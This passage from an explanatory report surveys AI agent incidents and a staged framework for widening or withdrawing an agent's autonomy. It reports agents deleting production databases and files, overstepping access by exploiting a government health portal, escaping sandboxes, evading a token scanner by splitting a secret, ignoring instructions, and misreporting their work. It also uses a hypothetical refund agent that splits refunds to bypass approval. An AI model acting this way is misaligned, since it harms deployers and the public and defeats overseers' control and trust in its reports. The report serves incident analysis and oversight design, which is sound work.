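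Several signs were visible beforehand. The token was in a file the agent could read. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged in December 2025 a "critical bug" in how the product's planning mode enforced its limits. PocketOS could have found the first two signs in a morning, though Crane says he did not know that a token for domains could delete anything.

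Crane answered to his customers and blamed both vendors. Railway changed its API so that every deletion now waits 48 hours, also delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to review its token screens. Tom's Hardware reads the company's post as an admission of some culpability. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for agents, whose predefined tools supposedly make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong record.

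Crane emphasized a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advises caution about details from the chatbot itself. Railway confirms the delete command and the token, but nobody can confirm the agent's explanation for sending the command.

### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption whose cause is disputed. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention. GeekWire covers both the Financial Times report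 and Amazon's reply.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", Amazon told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

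The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that the agent deleted the environment. A role with overly broad permissions is a fault in access control, and it also let the agent do the damage. Amazon adds that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the error but points out that an agent did. Amazon does have a point, since it blamed a much worse, 15-hour AWS outage the previous October on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

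Amazon denied that the agent's autonomy was the problem, but its remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that this incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Managers had also set a target for using the tool. Engadget calls it an "80 percent weekly use goal" and says Amazon tracked adoption closely, while Huang says engineers had to use the tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Requiring four-fifths of all work to go through the tool may give reviewers far more to read, while requiring four in five engineers to open it once a week would hardly affect them. Neither source shows that the target contributed to the outage.

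In March 2026 Amazon held a mandatory meeting about several outages. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times quoted internal documents that mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. This makes the worry about targets more reasonable, but it doesn't show how many of the outages an agent caused. He and colleagues provide better evidence on targets. At the software company they studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code after management asked for twice the output.

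### A breach that took 83 days to report

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research Australian medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent asked the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare for data that wasn't public and didn't get it. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, and it read files that weren't public.

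Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. The breach happened before dawn on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
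| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies know | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, which may excuse the first 54 days of delay. The next 29 are harder to excuse because the company already knew. The government also shares the blame. Its systems hadn't detected the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

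The harm seems to have been small. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and that the deputy prime minister said the portal held aggregated statistics. But patients would have waited just as long for a warning if the files had held their records.

No one was watching the agent closely enough to stop it. The visible warning sign was the failed request. PocketOS's agent also worked around an obstacle. In both cases, anyone reading the log at that moment would have had a reason to step in.

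A month later, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI had apologised for the Medicare breach and set up an Australian task force. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. He said staff now monitor models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he credited this monitoring with allowing OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, though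 the 48-hour figure comes from the company itself.

The hearing was accountability in Bovens's sense, but it had few consequences. OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, although the government now plans to make such reports compulsory.

### A television season and a professor's notes

Most public cases come from programming, where agents arrived early and can often delete things. Two cases from late 2026 come from other kinds of work.

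In October, sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server shortly before the files vanished. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup, but its programme director did not rule out AI, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The raw footage survived, but hundreds of people must help recut the season, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

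This case is weak evidence about agents. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* points out that nobody has said publicly what the agent's job was. TV4 has also kept the details of its investigation private. The backup failure isn't in dispute, and it would have been just as damaging if a person had deleted the files. Attributing the incident to "the human factor" doesn't identify who was accountable.

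In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. The agent deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox.

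Unlike Replit's agent, this one left a message that correctly reported what it had deleted and asked whether Baude could restore the files. The message was useful because a separate copy of the files existed. The warning sign was that the agent could delete files it had no need to change. Few people would think about permissions before a job as dull as renumbering pages, so a company can't rely on staff to notice the risk before each task.

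### Signs and how to check for them

| Sign | Where it appeared | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials wider than the task | PocketOS's domain token, the AWS engineer's role | List every login and key that the agent's process can read, including those in unrelated files, and try each on a dummy record outside the task |
| Limits that exist only as text | Replit's freeze, Yue's instruction to wait | For each written limit, ask the integrator which piece of software blocks the action. If nobody can say, treat the limit as missing |
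| A stop nobody has tested | Yue's commands from her phone | During a long test job, use the stop from the on-call person's own device and count the actions that follow |
| Agent reports that logs contradict | Replit's claim that rollback wouldn't work | Each month, compare 20 of the agent's status messages with the records of the systems it acted on |
| Ways round a refusal | PocketOS's failed login, the refused request for health data | Search the logs for denied requests and read the next ten actions after each |
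| Usage targets that outrun review | The company with the doubling target, and possibly Amazon | Plot the agent's output and the hours of human review together, and ask whether review has a target too |
| Backups nobody has restored | PocketOS, the Swedish television season | Restore last night's backup to an empty system and time it |
| No named owner | The "human factor" at TV4 | Ask three people separately who can suspend the agent tonight, and see whether they give the same name |
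| Slow discovery or notice | The Medicare portal | Have the agent's login attempt a harmless forbidden action. Time how long staff take to notice, then how long to reach someone at the affected organisation |

The first two signs have the strongest support, because they appear in several independent cases and contributed directly to the harm. Usage targets have the weakest support, since nobody has tied one to a particular failure. Outsiders are also partly guessing when they report a missing owner, because a company may have an owner it chooses not to name.

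Ownership is harder to settle when one agent works across departments. James Cook, a consultant at IBM, described to Aquino an agent that answers an employee's question about parental leave. It might explain the policy, calculate eligibility, suggest a plan and file the request. If the advice is wrong, the personnel, IT and compliance departments could each assume that another department owns the agent. Asking one person in each department who owns it would reveal this in a few minutes.

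The search for denied requests would also be useful for the invented refund agent. Suppose the agent tries to refund $140 and the payment service rejects it because refunds above $100 need a clerk's approval. The agent then issues two $70 refunds to the same card. Each is within the limit, and together they barely change the daily total. The customer may be entitled to the $140, so nobody complains. But the agent has bypassed the clerk, and the company would find out only by reading what happened after the rejection.

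### What case reports can't show

Nobody can work out from these cases how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the deployments. If a deployer hears of five refund agents that paid the wrong people, those could be five out of 50 or five out of 50,000.

The cases that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Lemkin, Yue and Crane all described their own losses on X, where striking stories spread fast. The AWS interruption became public because employees talked to a newspaper. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach itself, and companies told the Australian parliament that such reports were at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Other errors stay hidden because the company restores a backup without telling anyone or never discovers the error.

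Warning signs are harder to interpret because the case reports leave out successful deployments. Suppose 1,000 companies run similar agents, 10 of them have a serious failure, and all 10 had given their agents wider credentials than the task required. If 900 of the other 990 had done the same, then 10 of the 910 companies with the sign failed, or 1.1%, which is hardly more than the 1% for all companies. If only 90 of the others had done so, then 10 of 100 failed, and wide credentials are a strong warning sign. Reports on the 10 failures alone can't distinguish these two cases. People also find warning signs more easily once they know the outcome.

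A deployer can still act on some of the signs without knowing these numbers. Limiting what an agent's login can access usually takes little effort, and it works however common such failures are elsewhere. The case for acting without the numbers is weaker when the remedy is expensive, such as having a person approve every action, because the company then needs to know how much harm the remedy would prevent.

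The security company Cyera attempted a broader count in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study, the researchers reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. In 188 cases, a company's own agent caused harm without an attacker or malicious employee. The study recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of them from deleted data. It shows what kinds of damage occur better than a few anecdotes do, but it can't give a failure rate because it, too, relies on public reports. Cyera also sells protection against this kind of loss.

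Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. This assumes that the person would have refused, which Anthropic's testers seldom did. People might do better if they were asked only about irreversible actions, since they would see far fewer prompts. But a person at PocketOS who was asked, during work on staging, to approve deleting a volume identified by a string of letters and digits might still have agreed for the reason the agent gave, that the volume seemed to belong to staging.

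It is also uncertain whether less autonomy would have helped in the other cases. Lemkin and Yue had already told their agents to wait for approval, so the agents were already supposed to have little autonomy. Narrower permissions would have helped both more than another instruction. At AWS, an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand, and no one can say how likely that was. Baude's is the clearest case in which less autonomy would have helped. If the agent had needed his approval for each deletion, it would have been waiting for him when he came back from lunch, and he would presumably have said no.

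### What incident databases add

Two public databases collect such cases. The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number, gathers the reports about it, and lists the organisations and systems involved by role. Its pages for the Australian government list OpenAI as both developer and deployer in the Medicare breach. Listing roles is helpful because press reports often don't make clear who was running the agent. The other database is the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

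An incident database is most useful for looking up a product before buying it. The AI Incident Database has a page for Railway's API, *Railway API*, which leads to the PocketOS case. An integrator could search for every component in its design in under an hour. Finding nothing would be only mildly reassuring, because a new or obscure product has had little chance to appear.

The entries are unreliable on how much damage occurred. The monitor's summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is labeled as AI-generated, and the accompanying text refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss, but Railway recovered that database too. Early reports describe the damage as it looks at the time, and an entry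 based on them stays wrong unless someone corrects it.

The databases also differ on what happened to Yue's inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it tried to delete them. The latter entry dates from 18 June 2026, almost four months after the event, so a company that checked that database in the spring would not have found it.

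A deployer should therefore use a database entry to find and read the first-hand accounts, including any later reply from the vendor. It can also record its own failures in more detail than a database does. For each failure, the refund company could note what the agent's login allowed it to do, which check should have caught the error, how long staff took to notice, and how many similar requests the agent had handled correctly that month. Public reports nearly always lack that last figure, but the company already has it in its logs.

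## When should an agent's freedom be widened, narrowed or withdrawn?

A company that logs both its agent's failures and the cases it handled correctly can use them to decide whether to give the agent more freedom or less. The World Economic Forum recommends an "earned approach", in which authority grows only when test evidence supports it and monitoring shows stable behaviour in live work. Its playbook puts a promotion gate, a list of required evidence, before each expansion. The playbook gives no numbers, so the company has to choose them.

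### Four stages

An agent can start in shadow mode and be given more freedom as evidence supports it. The risk owner in the table is the manager who accepts the risk on the company's behalf.

| Stage | Evidence needed to leave it | Who supplies the evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode: the agent proposes and staff do the work | The agent and its reviewers meet the reliability target on held-out cases, and staff can reconstruct old proposals from the logs | Vendor: the exact model version, its known faults and access to logs. Integrator: results on the deployer's own cases | Named owner and risk owner |
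| 2. Approval of every action | Reviewers catch enough planted errors, and staff stop the agent fast enough in a drill | Integrator: planted-error results and drill times. Vendor: a record of what its review screen shows | The same two and the reviewers' supervisor |
| 3. Approval of risky actions only | A type of action meets the target without approval, and its mistakes cost less than the approvals | Integrator: results for each type of action. Vendor: incidents at other customers on the same version | The same two and the manager whose budget bears the losses |
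| 4. Review of a sample afterwards | No higher stage exists, but the agent needs fresh evidence to stay here | Integrator: retests every three months. Vendor: notice of changes | Named owner and risk owner, every three months |

The vendor wants a sale and the integrator usually gets paid at launch, so both have a reason to want the agent to pass. The deployer's staff should therefore decide which answers count as correct and which errors to plant. The World Economic Forum wants companies to decide in advance what happens when the person running the agent and the risk owner disagree. A simple rule is to keep the agent at the lower stage until they agree.

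### Where the thresholds come from

The invented refund company sets four thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the agent and clerks together | Lower confidence bound of at least 95% | Judgement |
| Planted errors caught | 35 of 40 | Cost of harm |
| Stop time, from the start of a fault to the last refund | 10 minutes | Cost of harm |
| Old decisions that staff can reconstruct | 38 of 40 | Judgement |

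A runaway agent that issues five refunds a minute, each up to $100, can lose the company $500 a minute. If the company is willing to lose at most $5,000 in one incident, it has 10 minutes to notice the problem and stop the agent.

The threshold for planted errors takes a little more work. Suppose one forged request to change bank details gets past the email check each week, and each one that a clerk approves costs $400. Over 50 working weeks, the company would lose $20,000 if clerks approved them all. To keep the loss under $5,000, they have to catch at least 75%. Catching 30 of 40 planted errors wouldn't be enough to establish that, because a weaker team could do it by luck. Clerks whose true rate was exactly 75% would catch 35 or more only about 4% of the time, so the company makes 35 the pass mark. (This assumes that clerks catch forgeries as often as they catch other planted errors, which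 the company should check once it has planted enough forgeries.)

Both calculations start from a tolerable loss of $5,000, which someone has to choose because no formula gives it. It is easier to choose badly when customers bear the loss.

The other two thresholds depend almost entirely on judgement. The company could base its reliability target on how often clerks were right before it introduced the agent, but it would still have to decide whether matching them is good enough. Reconstructing 38 of 40 decisions supports a claim that staff could explain at least 85% of all decisions. Whether 85% is acceptable depends on what customers are owed, and a company that refuses refunds to people who badly need the money should probably require a higher percentage.

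### The refund agent fails at the second stage

The refund agent spends 20 working days in shadow mode while clerks handle all 1,000 daily requests by hand. The clerks also work through held-out cases on the review screen, and together they and the agent get 964 of 1,000 right, which is enough to pass. Staff reconstruct 39 of 40 proposals, and the two owners sign.

At the second stage, a clerk has to approve each of the 1,000 daily proposals. Spending 6 minutes on each would take 100 hours and save nothing, so the company allows 2 minutes. Review then takes 33 hours, and the company appears to save 67. Over the first month, clerks refuse about 25 proposals a day. A manager argues that this 2.5% override rate shows the agent is ready for the next stage.

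But the agent got about 50 of every 1,000 requests wrong in shadow mode, so the clerks must be approving at least 25 wrong decisions a day. They also caught only 22 of the 40 planted errors. Without those two measurements, the 2.5% would have made the agent look excellent.

The stop drill fails too, because it takes 27 minutes.

The second stage relies on the clerks who have just failed the test, so the company can't simply keep the agent there. Instead, it has the clerks review only the 200 proposals the agent is least sure of, at 6 minutes each, and handle the other 800 requests by hand. The clerks then have the review workload of the third stage, but the agent still can't act alone. If they catch more planted errors, they probably missed the earlier ones because they had too many proposals to review and too little time for each. If they don't, the company should examine the review screen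 and the training.

This again takes 100 staff-hours a day and costs the company about $27,000 more than two-minute reviews would over the next 20 working days. A manager who has promised savings will be under pressure to avoid that expense, which is one reason to require the risk owner's signature as well.

A second attempt also makes a lucky pass more likely. If the pass mark stayed at 35, clerks who truly catch 75% of errors would pass at least one of two attempts about 8% of the time. The company raises the second mark to 36, which lowers the chance to about 6%, and plants new errors. The clerks catch 37. Meanwhile, the integrator has added an alarm that sounds when refunds run at twice the usual rate, and the next drill takes 8 minutes. The agent enters the third stage 12 weeks after the trial began.

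### Why most approvals stay

The agent now carries out 800 decisions a day without prior approval, and clerks audit 5% of them. Clerks approve the other 200 before the agent acts. For simplicity, those 200 include every change of bank details and every refund above $100. The manager then asks to drop the approvals and rely on the audit for all 1,000 decisions.

The company can't drop approvals and still meet its target, because reliability would fall to the 95.0% that the agent reaches alone. The lower bound on 1,000 cases is about 94%.

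Suppose 60 of the 200 daily approvals are for small refunds on unopened items. The agent gets 98% of these right, despite its low stated confidence. Reviewing them takes 6 hours and costs $120 a day, and it prevents at most one or two wrong refunds, most of them well under $100. These refunds can move to the fourth stage, while changes of bank details remain at the third and account deletion remains prohibited.

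### Triggers that don't wait for a meeting

The World Economic Forum lists events after which an agent should be approved again, including incidents, drift in its behaviour, and changes to its tools, scope or authority. It says an agent should be contained immediately if it starts accumulating credentials or influencing what its supervisors see. The company also has to decide what the agent may do in the hours before anyone can meet. At the refund company, any clerk may narrow the agent's freedom, but only those who sign for a stage may widen it.

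| Trigger | What happens at once | What restores the freedom |
|---|---|---|
| One severe error, such as a payment to a stranger | The payment service removes that permission, and the agent can still answer questions | Staff find the cause, fix it and replay the case several times |
| Clerks miss 4 of the last 10 planted errors | Two clerks must approve each risky action | Clerks catch 35 of 40 new planted errors |
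| A backlog that would push reviews below 6 minutes | The software holds the extra cases until the next day | The company has enough clerks for the queue |
| A new model version | The new version runs in shadow mode while the old one carries on. If the vendor has withdrawn the old one, clerks do the work | The new version qualifies |
| The named owner leaves, or doesn't renew her approval that week | Her deputy takes over. If there is no deputy, the agent loses its payment permissions | A new owner reads the evidence and signs |

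When a clerk misses one planted error, someone should check the clerk's other approvals from that day. A single miss is a poor reason to restrict the agent, because good clerks who are given two planted errors a day and catch 90% of them still miss about one a week. They would miss four or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, while clerks who catch 55%, as the refund clerks did at first, would miss that many about 73% of the time.

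The backlog rule matters most when somebody is ill. With one of three clerks away, the other two have about 14 hours to do 20 hours of review. They can give 140 cases the full 6 minutes each, and the other 60 customers wait a day longer. Without the rule, the clerks would probably speed up and nobody would record the change.

Withdrawing an agent makes sense if the same trigger fires three times in a quarter, if the vendor can't produce its logs, or if oversight takes more time than the agent saves. The World Economic Forum advises revoking the agent's access, closing its automated jobs and reassigning its tasks, so that nothing keeps running unsupervised.

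The company also needs people to do the work when the agent is switched off. If it has kept only enough staff for the 36 hours of work a day that careful oversight and corrections require, those staff can handle 360 requests a day by hand, and the queue grows by 640 customers a day. A manager will then be very reluctant to switch the agent off. Before it lets the clerks go, the company should arrange temporary staff or decide how slow a service it will accept.

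### How OpenAI withdrew an agent and brought it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which an agent's freedom was withdrawn. Staff had limited use of a new model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, they told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark called for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

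In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model's attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following several weeks.

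A refund company could copy the replay test. It should run each case several times because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a model may not repeat its mistake on every run. OpenAI has published little evidence to support restoring access, though. It gives no catch rate and describes every miss as low-severity. Yet one miss was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out. If a refund agent tries to send $400 to a stranger and a network fault stops the payment, the company should still treat the attempt as a severe error.

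In September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. At $500 a minute, a refund agent could lose $75,000 in that time unless it reached its daily limit first. A company that tests only its alarm would miss this kind of delay between the alert and the stop.

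OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had kept a few network connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, but when it set agents to attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI is now training the models without internet access and will do so until it considers its safeguards adequate, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

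Shadow mode is safe only if the agent really can't act. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the sandbox to contain them. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. A deployer should test the limits on an agent's login before shadow mode begins.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

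On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Mint reports that in tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. It was also less likely to ease off when a task got difficult. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication.

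The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, never went beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. The next version fell short on scope, even though a deployer could reasonably have concluded from Astra's result that the problem was solved and set its agent to take every update automatically. OpenAI caught the regression before release, but a deployer can't count on a vendor to catch every one, and the vendor's tests may not cover one that matters for refunds.

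OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to a summary from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. None of these accounts gives a numerical threshold for release, so outsiders can't tell by what margin the new model met it.

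GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. thezvi, a commentator on AI, expects tests to become more misleading over time and infers from similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. This is a guess about a trend, but it gives deployers good reason to put more weight on audits of live work and to compare the agent's reports with the payment records.

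### How fast to extend autonomy

Restricting an agent also has drawbacks. The 60 unnecessary approvals took clerks six hours a day and used attention they needed for forged requests. They also gave the clerks daily practice at approving proposals that were nearly always right. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, so a cautious company that requires too many approvals may get worse review than a bolder one that requires few.

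OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 is designed to reduce interruptions. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the guide's suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should ask when the scope changes substantially and before it does anything irreversible. Developers can also let it ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. These defaults are sensible, but they are only instructions, so the permission system has to enforce the requirement to ask before irreversible actions.

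OpenAI also argues for moving ahead because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some problems appear only in limited real use. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, warned in Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully mitigated it. The GitHub episode supports both views. Limited use revealed a fault that the tests had missed. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already used the model's method in their own entries. The disagreement is therefore mostly about actions that nobody can undo. By contrast, a company that tests small refunds to the original card risks little by learning from live mistakes.

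The best reason to hold back on widening an agent's freedom is that a good record on routine cases is weak evidence about rare ones. In 12 weeks, the refund agent handles 60,000 requests but sees only 12 forged changes of bank details, one a week. If it flags all 12, the company can be 95% confident only that the agent misses fewer than about 22% of forgeries. After a year and 50 forgeries without a miss, that figure is still about 6%. Testers can gather evidence faster by staging forgeries, but only of the kinds they think of.

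A company can reasonably use the 60,000 requests to justify moving quickly on routine refunds. For bank details, it should count forgeries.

### Decisions that stay with people

Shavit and colleagues wanted developers to bar agents from some actions entirely. On a similar view about decisions that affect individuals, a person should decide whether to close a customer's account for fraud, however accurate the agent becomes. The customer may know things that aren't in the records, and she can ask a person for reasons and hold that person to them. If the accusation is wrong, the agent's accuracy about nearly everyone else doesn't help her.

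The reply is that this principle harms people. Suppose the refund company accuses 1,000 customers of fraud each year, and 5% of the accusations are wrong when clerks decide, compared with 2% when the agent does. Keeping the decision with clerks means wrongly accusing 30 more customers a year. If the clerks sign off on accusations in seconds, those customers' cases don't even get careful consideration.

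The reply is right about clerks who sign without reading, but less convincing as an argument for handing over the decision, because the 2% may be too low. To measure the agent's accuracy, the company needs to know which accusations were correct, and it usually learns that from the same records the agent used. If an innocent customer never had a chance to explain, the company may count the accusation against her as correct.

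Keeping people in this decision is also cheap. A thousand accusations a year is four each working day. If a clerk spends half an hour on each and speaks to the customer before she sees the agent's assessment, the work takes two hours and costs $40 a day. The company could also require the clerk and the agent to agree before it closes an account. It would miss some fraud, but it would accuse fewer innocent people than if either decided alone.
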